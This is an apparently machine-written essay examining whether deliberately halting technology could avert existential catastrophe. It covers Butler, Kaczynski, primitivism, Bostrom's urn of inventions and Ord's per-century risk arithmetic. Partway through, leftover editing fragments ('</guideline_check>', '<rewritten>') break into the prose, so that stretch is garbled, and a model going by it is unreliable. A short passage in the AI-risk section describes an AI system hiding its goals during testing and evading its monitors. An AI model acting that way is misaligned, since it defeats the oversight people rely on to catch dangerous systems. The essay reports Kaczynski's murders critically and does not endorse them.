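# Deliberately halting technological civilisation to avoid existential catastrophe: the argument and its strongest objections

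## What would it mean to halt technological civilisation, and who has argued for it?

Halting technological civilisation would mean deliberately bringing technological development to a lasting stop, whether or not people also gave up the machines they already have. Writers have urged this since at least the mid-nineteenth century, most of them because they thought machines degrade human life. A different argument is that if further development is almost sure to end in a disaster from which humanity could never recover, stopping might be the smaller loss, even if that loss were very great.

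The survival argument takes its terms from the study of existential risk, a field that philosophers and scientists have developed since about 2000, and its conclusion from an older tradition of hostility to machines. The two traditions have had little to do with each other. Most people who study existential risk want technology to continue under better control, and most opponents of industrial society have not based their case on the far future.

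### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, later sorted such catastrophes into four kinds. He defined them in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has roughly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. In extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses and does not recover, levels off at a lower stage, or keeps rising and collapsing. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a form that is irreparably bad, such as a world of advanced machines with nobody conscious left to benefit from them. In subsequent ruination, humanity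 reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

Longtermists hold that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. They care so much about these losses because nearly all the people who could ever live would live in the future, and they think a life counts for no less because it comes later. Bostrom estimated that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10^16 further lives of ordinary length, around a million times the present population.

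Under Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation, a permanent halt to technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died, because humanity would never reach maturity. An argument for such a halt for humanity's sake can therefore succeed only if the existential catastrophes it would prevent are far worse. Bostrom's scheme allows for this, since he put stagnation and extinction in the same class without holding that they are equally bad.

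### How much to give up

Proposals for a halt differ enormously in what they would have people do without. From the mildest to the most drastic, they are:

- A narrow halt, which stops one dangerous technology or line of research while the rest continues. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued for something of this sort in 2000, under the name "relinquishment".
- A freeze, which stops all new technology and keeps what exists. Hospitals, tractors and power stations would stay, and so would nuclear weapons.
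- Dismantling to a pre-industrial way of life, in which people give up engines, electricity and synthetic fertiliser and go back to farming and handicraft.
- A return to foraging, which gives up agriculture as well.

"Primitivism" covers only the last two, whatever the reason for recommending them. Someone who wants to freeze technology at its present level, or wants governments to ban research on a certain class of pathogens, is not a primitivist.

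People can easily mistake an argument for one step on this scale for an argument for a more extreme one. Evidence that one technology is very dangerous supports a narrow halt to that technology. A case for foraging needs much more, because it has to show that every milder step would fail. People would also have to give up far more with each step, and it is not obvious that they would be safer, since foragers could not fight a nuclear war but also could not deflect an asteroid.

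### From Butler to Anti-Tech Resistance

One of the earliest proposals to give up machinery for fear of what it would become is at least half a joke. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery, less than four years after Darwin had published it. He argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship Great Eastern faster than any plant or animal could evolve, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day be to machines what intellect is to humans. He concluded that humanity was building its own successors, and he called for "war to the death" against every machine and a return to "the primeval condition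 of the race".

It is hard to say how far he meant it. Earlier in the letter he had supposed that people would probably live better under the machines than they do now, as well kept as horses and dogs, because the machines would need them as attendants, physicians and midwives. Subordination therefore troubles him more than extinction. He also answered the objection that destroying the machines is already impossible, writing that this would only prove that the servitude has begun. This last point is the serious one, because a society can come to depend on its machines so heavily that it can no longer really choose to give them up.

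Nine years later, Butler imagined a country that had acted on the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which he recalled in a preface had grown out of the letter. A professor there publishes a work proving that machines will supplant the human race, and he convinces his compatriots. They destroy all machinery that has not been in use for more than 271 years, a figure they reach through a series of compromises, and forbid all further invention. On the scale above, this is a partial dismantling combined with a freeze.

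The fictional professor reasons more carefully than the writer of the letter. He does not claim that machines are dangerous yet, but he argues that they have developed enormously in a thousand years, while animals and plants develop slowly, and that the world may last for millions of years more. That machines have little consciousness in his own day is therefore no security against what they may become, and he thinks it safer to "nip the mischief in the bud". This precautionary argument does not require disaster to be certain. Butler later regretted that some reviewers had treated these chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd.

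In the novel, the revolution brings misery and years of civil war, in which half the population dies. The opponents of machinery invent new weapons to win. They burn the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics, but about three centuries later antiquarians begin to work out from the surviving fragments how the machines had worked, with no thought of using them again. Butler was writing satire, and his numbers aren't evidence, but he identified three practical difficulties that any real attempt to dismantle technology would face: the deaths, the temptation to exempt one's own side, and the survival of knowledge.

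Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, gave the tradition a theory in *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society* (1964). He used the word "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, in administration, advertising and schooling as much as in engineering. He argued that technique had become autonomous, because each efficient method creates problems that call for further methods, and those who decline to adopt them lose ground to those who do. If he was right, nobody controls this process, and it is not obvious who could decide to stop it. Ellul did not propose a programme for dismantling technological society.

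Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023), an American mathematician, turned this sort of diagnosis into a call for revolution. He taught for two years at the University of California, Berkeley, and then moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted sixteen bombs, murdering Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray and injuring 23 other people, some very badly. The Washington Post printed his manifesto in September 1995, after he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. His brother recognised the ideas and phrasing, and federal agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998, received life sentences without parole, and died in prison.

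Some who share his hostility to industry have condemned the killings. The French anti-industrial collective Pièces et main d'œuvre, in *Lille et les techies néo-bolcheviques*, calls them stupid, repugnant and much less explosive than the manifesto. Pacifist primitivists have also criticised his violence.

In his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski argued mainly from freedom and dignity. He held that people need goals that take effort to reach, need to reach at least some of them, and for the most part need to do so on their own initiative. He called this the "power process" and thought that industrial society had disrupted it. He expected worse to come, because technology would increasingly adjust people to the system instead of the system to people. This would happen in small steps, each taken for a humane reason, such as giving a drug to a depressed patient or treating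 a trait that leads to crime. Techniques that began as optional would often become hard to refuse. For example, once most children went through a programme that made them keen to study, a child whose parents refused it would become unemployable. Kaczynski granted that the system might eventually reduce suffering to a low level, but he rejected it anyway because he thought people would permanently lose their autonomy.

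Disaster has a smaller place in the manifesto, where it means the breakdown of industrial society. Kaczynski argued that the bigger the system grows, the worse its collapse will be, so if it is to collapse it had better do so soon. An early collapse may well do less harm than a late one if collapse is coming anyway, but if the system might have survived, hastening its end causes a disaster that need not have happened. He thought the system's survival would be decided within 40 to 100 years and did not claim to know the outcome. He conceded that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, since the world's population can no longer feed itself without advanced technology. He answered partly that many people value freedom and dignity more than a long life. Perhaps they do, but he was proposing to make that choice for billions of people who had not agreed to it.

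By 2016 Kaczynski had shifted his emphasis from the loss of freedom to extinction. In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which he wrote in prison, he argued from a theory of competing "self-propagating systems" that technological society, if it continues, will destroy the biosphere and all complex life with it.

John Zerzan, an American anarchist and the main theorist of modern anarcho-primitivism, thinks humanity went wrong long before the steam engine. He traces domination and alienation to the beginnings of agriculture and the division of labour, and even to language, number and art, which in his view put symbols between people and the world. He wants humanity to return to foraging. In the eighteenth century, Rousseau had described life before agriculture favourably, but he did not propose returning to it.

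The most visible organised group in this tradition today is Anti-Tech Resistance, which activists founded in France in 2022 and which draws heavily on Kaczynski's books. It wants to "dismantle the technological system" (quoted in French in Casse-rôles' *Balance ton smartphone*, 2025), which includes economic and political arrangements as well as machines. People would then live with pre-industrial technology. The group works openly and is known for conferences, protests and blockades. In a press release, *European Cyber Week* (2024), it took credit for the cancellation of a talk at a security event in Rennes, where its members objected to the military use of artificial intelligence. Several groups on the French left regard it as reactionary.

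Other opponents of technology have committed arson and more serious violence. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) described anti-technology extremism as decades old but increasingly visible, with a series of attacks across Europe and North America.

### Spoiled lives and final disasters

People in this history object to technology for two reasons, and can hold one without the other. Some think it spoils life by making people dependent, idle, watched or estranged from nature. Others expect it to end in disaster. If someone proved that technology would never cause a catastrophe, Zerzan would have no reason to change his mind, and the Kaczynski of 1995 would have very little. A person who feared only disaster would have to abandon the case for a halt.

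The violent fringe is divided over its reasons as well. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, finds that its factions all believe modern technology is an existential threat but disagree about what the threat is. Insurrectionary anarchists believe an elite will use technology to build a "prison-society". Eco-extremists side with nature against humanity and are not fighting for a better future. An eco-extremist might welcome the conclusion that technological civilisation should be halted, but could not use an argument for it that starts from the value of humanity's future.

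The two complaints can overlap. If life were spoiled badly enough, for everyone and permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe of the kind Bostrom calls flawed realisation. The lasting technological control of human behaviour that the manifesto predicts might qualify. Butler's comfortable servitude is a harder case, because the answer depends on how much one thinks self-government is worth to people who are otherwise well looked after.

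### The argument

The case for halting in order to avoid catastrophe can do without any complaint about the quality of modern life. In its strongest form it runs:

1. If technological development continues, an existential catastrophe is nearly certain.
2. That catastrophe would destroy nearly everything of long-term value.
3. A halt would prevent it and leave a future worth having.
4. No less costly course would do as well.
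5. So humanity should halt.

None of the writers above defends all five steps in these terms. The argument combines the longtermists' view of what is at stake with the primitivists' remedy, or a milder version of it. It is stronger than the arguments either group usually gives for a halt.

Someone could accept premise (1) and still expect the next few decades to pass safely. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is similar but more guarded, since he claims only that continued development will at some point make civilisation's devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Premise (2) excludes disasters that kill a great many people but from which humanity recovers. A drastic halt might be just as terrible as one of these, so the argument needs a loss that a halt could not easily match.

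Premise (3) contains two claims, and either could fail without the other. The first is that the halt would work, which requires it to last and to cover whatever would have caused the catastrophe. The second is that the life that follows would be good enough to be worth saving. "Worth having" has to mean much better than the outcome (2) describes, rather than as good as the best future that technology might bring, because a permanent halt is permanent stagnation.

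Premise (4) compares the halt with alternatives such as slower development, stronger institutions and better defences. It also compares each kind of halt with milder ones, so an advocate of dismantling must explain why a freeze would not be enough. But (4) does not establish that the halt is worthwhile, because even the least harmful measure that works could do more harm than it prevents. The argument overcomes this difficulty only because (1) and (2) are so extreme. If nearly everything is nearly certain to be lost otherwise, almost any sacrifice is justified. If either premise were weaker, the harm done by the halt would matter a great deal.

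Few longtermists accept the conclusion, although (2) is close to what they already believe about extinction. Most put the chance of catastrophe well below near-certainty. They also think a permanent halt would mean losing most of what they hope to protect, and generally prefer restricting particular dangerous technologies.

Accepting all five steps would not settle whether anyone may force humanity to halt. A person can think that everyone would do well to give up alcohol without thinking that he may break into their houses and smash the bottles. The conclusion in (5) is about what it would be best for people to do together. It gives no individual, movement or government a right to impose the halt on those who refuse, which would need a separate argument. Kaczynski ran together the questions of whether humanity should halt and whether anyone may force it to, and his killings would still have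 been murder even if the argument for (5) were sound.

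## Why would anyone think catastrophe is nearly certain?

Premise (1), that continued technological development makes an existential catastrophe nearly certain, fits poorly with the record so far. People have had steam engines for about three centuries and nuclear weapons for about eighty years without destroying themselves. Defenders of the premise therefore have to explain why the future will be so much worse than the past. One explanation is that powerful groups that show restraint lose out to their competitors, and that this competition has only recently become global. Another is that inventors will sooner or later find something that the world's present institutions cannot cope with. A third argument, which needs no theory of competition or invention, is that even a modest risk will almost surely lead to catastrophe eventually if it recurs every century.

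### Competition

Kaczynski (2011) set out a theory of "self-propagating systems" in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* and later expanded it in *Anti-Tech Revolution*. He means systems that tend to promote their own survival and spread, either by growing or by giving rise to new systems with some of the same traits. Examples include wolf packs, nations, corporations, political parties and subcultures. Their members need not intend this. The systems best suited to surviving and spreading will tend to survive and spread, which he admits is a tautology.

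The argument is that selection favours short-term success. A trait that helps a group through the next five years may be fatal over two hundred, but a prudent group that fails in the first five years never benefits from its prudence. Kaczynski imagines a forested region shared by several small kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more land can grow more crops, feed more people and field a stronger army, so it eliminates rivals that spare their trees for the sake of the future. Eventually only reckless kingdoms remain, the forest disappears, and they all collapse. This could happen even if every king saw it coming, because none could stop it alone.

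Two further steps make the problem global. First, groups come to depend on the conditions around them, because preparing for the loss of those conditions takes resources that competitors put to more immediate use. A labour union, for example, could not outlive industrial society, whereas a band of foragers could usually outlive its tribe. Second, groups expand about as far as transport and communication allow. For most of history that was not far, so a group that ruined its surroundings did only local damage. Now a fairly small number of very powerful groups can operate everywhere, and each depends on a world that the others can disrupt. The world has also become complex and tightly linked, and Kaczynski points out that industrial systems with both properties are the most prone to catastrophic breakdown. He concludes that global disaster is nearly certain and expects it to leave nothing alive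 except perhaps bacteria, algae and other very simple organisms. He thinks the same would happen if machines replaced people, because his theory does not depend on human nature.

Kaczynski doubts that anyone could end the competition by establishing a single world power or a firm agreement among a few, given that the leading powers had failed to abolish nuclear weapons or limit carbon dioxide emissions. Even if someone did, he thinks the peace would not last. The world would be as complex and tightly linked as before. Without a common enemy to hold them together, factions within the victorious power would turn on one another. New groups would also keep appearing, and selection would favour those that could escape notice or suppression, until some grew strong enough to challenge the dominant power. His examples of such groups range from drug cartels and hackers to new corporations operating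 legally.

Kaczynski also raises what may be the best objection to his own theory. The cells of a mammal are self-propagating systems, yet apart from cancer they do not compete destructively, and they need no outside enemy to make them cooperate, so perhaps the world could become as well organised as a body. He replies that the mechanisms that make cells cooperate took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, usually with millions of individuals in each generation, and that every surviving lineage had to pass tests over short, medium and long periods. Global powers number only in the dozens or perhaps the hundreds, and each failure among them disrupts the whole world. The trials are therefore likely, he argues, to end in worldwide disaster long before selection has produced any restraint.

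The evolutionary scientists Waring, Wood and Szathmáry make a similar argument in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (2024). They hold that human groups have grown by exploiting their environment ever more intensively, and that rules for looking after a resource tend to emerge only once a society is as large as the resource. Selection could produce good rules for a whole planet only if there were a population of planetary societies, each with its own planet. *Evolution and sustainability*, in the same journal issue, discusses this difficulty as the "one planet problem".

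But Waring and colleagues draw a much weaker conclusion than Kaczynski. They think there is not yet enough evidence to judge how realistic a spiral of escalating competition is. They would expect any resulting extinction only in the very distant future, and they note that some people might survive even a nuclear winter. They also acknowledge that global environmental treaties already exist, even though their theory holds that selection works against them. And they accept that models of how groups evolve leave out complex thought and foresight.

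Groups can come to restrain themselves through selection, but also by foreseeing a danger and bargaining about it, or by learning from a disaster they survived. Kaczynski answers that any group that acts on its foresight loses power to those that do not. This is true in the forest example, where clearing trees brings immediate gains and the ruin comes generations later, but it is not true in general. A group loses very little by restraining itself if the reckless act would soon hurt the group itself, if a cheap substitute is available, or if rivals can check that everyone else is holding back too.

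Rivals have held back in some important cases. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States and the Soviet Union, with their allies, built up about 70,000 nuclear warheads, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A defender of the theory can say that deterrence put restraint in the superpowers' immediate interest. That seems fair, but the theory then predicts disaster only where recklessness brings quick gains and the harm arrives too late to deter anyone. Carbon dioxide emissions fit this description better than nuclear war does. Waring and colleagues show that emissions per person rise with human development across nations, and that total emissions rise with revenue across large corporations, which suggests that emitting still helps groups to succeed.

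The peace between the superpowers may also owe something to luck. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) cites an estimate, based on near misses, that they had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis alone had carried a risk of between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, however, have argued that the risk was always very low. If the higher estimates are right, the absence of nuclear war is poor evidence that rivals can restrain themselves indefinitely.

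Kaczynski suggests in a footnote that something like the story of the kingdoms, though more complicated, probably happened among the ancient Maya. Researchers have proposed deforestation as a cause of the Classic Maya decline, but *Northeast Yucatan hurricane activity during the Maya Classic and Postclassic periods* lists it alongside overpopulation, warfare and drought. *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* likewise treats single-cause explanations as inconsistent with the evidence, and notes that some states in the north rose while the population of the south fell. So the rival states did not all collapse together. Kaczynski could answer that the north survived because the Maya world was only loosely linked, and that a modern collapse would leave no such refuge. He may be right, but the Maya example would then show only the dangers of competition,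 and the claim that everyone would collapse at once would need other support.

Kaczynski's confidence is also hard to reconcile with his other beliefs. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* he argued that no society can accurately predict its own behaviour over any considerable period, and that societies can therefore never be under rational control. Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, objects that this fits poorly with Kaczynski's conviction that industrial society has only two possible futures, the eradication of humanity or a managed existence like that in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In the 2011 essay, Kaczynski likewise rejects designing a peaceful world order because nobody can predict the long-term behaviour of complex systems, even though he has just predicted how the most complex one will end.

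We can sometimes predict how a process will end without predicting its course. Nobody can predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but we can safely predict that a gambler who never stops playing will lose his money. This defence works for Kaczynski only if nearly every path leads to ruin, a claim he bases on seven propositions that he says he cannot prove. Moen concedes that technological progress is out of control, in the sense that nobody can predict it as control would require, and that it is an arms race in which those who hold back fall behind. These are good reasons to worry, but they are far from showing that disaster is nearly certain.

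The physicist David Deutsch would rule out such forecasts altogether. In remarks quoted in *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, he argues that science cannot predict anything whose course depends on the growth of knowledge, and that attempts to do so will lean towards bad outcomes, presumably because people can already see the problems but not the solutions. *David Deutsch on how to think about the future* asks how anybody could know which way such predictions lean if the answers are unknowable. This is a good question, because future knowledge will include new weapons as well as new remedies.

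Kaczynski also finds support in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have detected no other technological civilisations even though the galaxy ought to contain many. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had argued that self-destruction cannot explain this, because many civilisations would not all have destroyed themselves. Kaczynski replied that chance would not destroy them all, but a process common to every advanced civilisation could. This is a good reply to Kurzweil, but the lack of detections is just as easy to explain if hardly any civilisations ever arose, or if those that did are quiet. Kaczynski himself thought that estimates of billions of civilisations were wildly optimistic, and the fewer we should expect, the less there is to explain. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes a 1978 remark by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described the temptation to conclude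 either that humanity is among the first technical civilisations or that all of them destroy themselves, and who thought such despair "quite premature".

### The urn of inventions

A civilisation might also destroy itself because of what it discovers, regardless of its rivalries. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than good policy.

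Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have tried to persuade his colleagues to stay silent, but he could hardly have done so without telling them why. Governments could have closed physics departments, but some of the banned physicists would have worked out the reason. Governments could also have tried to confiscate all the glass or all the batteries, but many cities would have been destroyed before they finished. Bostrom considers this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic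 one, order breaks down completely, and whoever rebuilds faces the same threat because knowledge of the method survives.

No deep principle of nature seems to have ruled out cheap, easily made nuclear weapons. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The weapons are expensive and difficult to make because of their materials, and before 1933 nobody could have known that those materials would be hard to get.

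From this example Bostrom generalises to the vulnerable world hypothesis, on which continued development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his description of the present world, in which:

- states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose;
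- there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake;
- people and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

A world of this sort could be vulnerable in several ways, and he distinguishes four types:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"). Some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost surely devastate civilisation with it. The more destructive the technology, the less easy it has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If with the same effort they could release something that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.
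- Type 2a ("safe first strike"). Powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so. In the Cold War each superpower could hide missiles in submarines and retaliate after an attack. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have won, and fear alone could have started the war.
- Type 2b ("worse global warming"). A great many people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, and the harm adds up to devastation. In Bostrom's example the climate is several times more sensitive than it really is, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.
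- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"). A technology has a hidden danger, and even careful and well-coordinated people go ahead with it because they have misjudged the risk. The name comes from the very remote possibility that a physics experiment might convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Something close to type 0 has already come up. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15, because one form of lithium that they had expected to be inert contributed heavily to the reaction. Bostrom thinks it lucky that they got this calculation wrong and not the one about the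 atmosphere.

text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Type 1 risk depends on how many people belong to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would mean over 8,000 people today. He estimates that halving this number would cut the risk by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent, because a new weapon might need anywhere from one willing user to thousands to devastate civilisation, and a factor of two matters little across so wide a range. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is more hopeful. He argues that the group has no fixed membership, that totalitarianism drives a significant fraction of its members to extremes, and that opposing totalitarianism would therefore shrink it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so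 the size of this effect is unknown.

"Devastation" in the hypothesis means something far milder than extinction. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent would be about 1.2 billion people today, which as a share of population is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the risks, notes that some global catastrophes would lead to extinction and others would not. Bostrom chose a low threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic reforms, and a disaster well short of extinction is enough for that. He mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, which is the version premise (1) needs, but sets it aside. A person could be sure that the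 hypothesis as he defines it is true and still expect humanity to recover from the devastation.

Bostrom considers even the weaker version an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, since development might stop or the semi-anarchic condition might end. He looks mainly to stronger policing and global governance to change that condition, and considers a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising". An advocate of halting can use his examples but would have to argue separately that the world will stay semi-anarchic.

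Several writers doubt that invention is much like drawing balls from an urn. Ćirković thinks the picture is good enough for thought experiments but "quite suspicious" as a model of the real world. The urn model makes each discovery a surprise, whereas engineers build technologies out of earlier ones in steps they can explain. He proposes to map the possible technologies in advance, find the black balls, and leave them in the urn. He also complains that Bostrom attributes humanity's survival so far to luck, which is notoriously hard to prove.

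Bostrom had anticipated part of this. He suggests giving the balls different textures that hint at their colours, and attaching some of them to each other with elastic, so that drawing one drags others along. A more serious difficulty with mapping is that learning enough to identify a dangerous ball can mean having already drawn it. Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea of one that consumed the whole surface would seem absurd. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry to see the danger, anyone could start such a fire with a little oxygen and a strong spark.

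The example also weakens the common reassurance that if such a catastrophe were easy to cause, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen accepts that this argument has some force. But natural processes produce arrangements of matter at random, and there are so many possible arrangements that billions of years would cover almost none of them. People who understand what they are looking for can go almost directly to it.

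A more radical criticism is that the colours of the balls are not fixed. A forum essay, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, points out that one invention can be an antidote to another, as cheap and effective vaccines would be to an engineered disease. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, drawing many balls at a time is safer, since the antidote may be among them. Faster progress would also shorten the wait between a danger and its remedy. On this view, the urn is a reason to speed up progress, and halting just after drawing a black ball would be the worst possible choice.

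A critic replying to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objected that discovering a technology is not the same as deploying it. Someone may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. But far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, and the critic was unsure which consideration would matter more. The author replied that an antidote should count as one only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together. This rescues the argument only by assuming that such antidotes exist. Bostrom allows that some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones, may never have an adequate defence.

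Nielsen offers a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He sees a continuum between the two hypotheses, and points out that the world's place on it does not depend on physics alone, because whether a germ causes a pandemic, for example, depends on the immune systems it meets. Nobody currently has a good way of telling where on this continuum the world lies. This uncertainty is a reason to take black balls seriously, but it also means we cannot be nearly certain that one exists.

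### Small risks over many centuries

The danger could become overwhelming even if no single invention is a black ball. Kaczynski observed in another footnote that amateurs were starting to experiment with genetic engineering, and that thousands or millions of minute risks can add up to a very substantial one. If a million people each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent.

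The same arithmetic applies across time. If the risk of existential catastrophe is r in every century, independently of what happened before, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. For any r above zero, this falls towards zero as n grows. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. At that rate humanity would have an even chance of lasting a little under four centuries, and its longer prospects would be dismal:

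| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 30 centuries | 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | 0.4% | about 1 in 80 million |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

This is the simplest of the three arguments, and the only one whose conclusion must be true if its assumptions are. Unlike the vulnerable world hypothesis, it also deals directly with existential catastrophe. But it depends almost entirely on the assumption that r stays the same.

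Ord does not accept that assumption. He guesses that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. Given his one in six risk for this century, that implies that if humanity survives it, the chance of getting through all later centuries is about 60 per cent. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall below 60 per cent in less than three centuries. So he must expect the risk to drop a long way fairly soon.

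Ord attributes most of the existential risk to technologies that are still developing, with about one in ten for artificial intelligence and one in thirty for engineered pandemics, against one in a thousand for nuclear war. Some of this is transition risk, which comes from passing through a change and does not recur once the change is over. If people build very powerful AI safely, they do not have to take the same risk again every century. State risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, as the danger of nuclear war does while the arsenals exist. Ord thinks humanity can reduce this too, through better institutions and a more serious attitude to the danger. He considers the present level of risk unsustainable, so that within a few centuries humanity will either have reduced it or have destroyed itself.

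Humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls. If the risk began at one in six and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If it fell more slowly, to one in twelve in the second century, one in eighteen in the third and so on, the chance of lasting thirty centuries would be about a half, compared with 0.4 per cent if the risk stayed at one in six, but catastrophe would still be certain eventually. Humanity has some chance of surviving for ever only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total.

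There is a further problem, which would remain even if the risk never fell. Ord's one-in-six estimate partly reflects ignorance about how dangerous the world is. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is dangerous, with a one-in-three risk every century, and an even chance that it is perfectly safe. The risk for the first century is still one in six, but the chance of surviving thirty centuries is about 50 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the world is safe. Compounding a one-in-six risk century after century treats the centuries as independent, but surviving the early ones would be evidence that the world is safer than people had feared.

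An advocate of halting can reply that the risk has so far risen. Ord puts all natural risks together, from asteroids to supervolcanoes, at roughly one in ten thousand per century, so on his figures technology has multiplied the danger well over a thousandfold. Expecting this trend to reverse means relying on institutions that do not exist yet. The point is fair, and it makes Ord's optimism look more like a hope than a finding. But doubting his optimism is not enough to show that catastrophe is nearly certain. At a steady one in six per century, the chance of catastrophe would take more than sixteen centuries to reach 95 per cent, and it is hard to see what could justify confidence that nothing would lower the risk in all that time.

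### Artificial intelligence

The boldest recent claim of near-certainty is about AI alone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because developers do not know how to give such a system the goals they intend. Most specialists who have estimated the danger put it far lower. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median answers for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, gave 0.38 per cent. Both exercises predate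 the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are a weak guide to what the same people would say now. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model that helps to show what near-certainty would require. In it, disaster happens only if four layers of protection all fail. These include alignment, where powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, and oversight, where people can reliably detect and disable systems that do not. If the failures were independent and each layer had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the overall risk would be about 6 per cent. For the risk to reach 95 per cent, each layer would need a nearly 99 per cent chance of failing. However, the failures may well not be independent. A system that could hide its goals during testing might also escape the notice of the people monitoring it, in which case the layers would protect humanity much less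 than this calculation suggests.

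## How certain must catastrophe be before halting is the better bet?

Even if technology is 95 per cent likely to end in catastrophe, a permanent halt would certainly give up the remaining 5 per cent chance of avoiding it. That chance is very valuable if humanity might then flourish for a billion years. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. To be justified, a permanent halt would have to be a catastrophe of this kind. But nobody can be certain that the worse catastrophe would happen, so an advocate of halting needs to know how probable it must be.

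### The rule

Let s be the chance that the technological path avoids catastrophe, V_T the value of the future if it does, and V_H the value of a halted future. Count catastrophe as worth nothing. Weighing each outcome by its probability, carrying on is worth s × V_T, so halting is better only if

V_H > s × V_T.

If a halted future would be a tenth as good as a successful technological one, halting is the better bet only when catastrophe is more than 90 per cent likely. If it would be a thousandth as good, the probability has to exceed 99.9 per cent.

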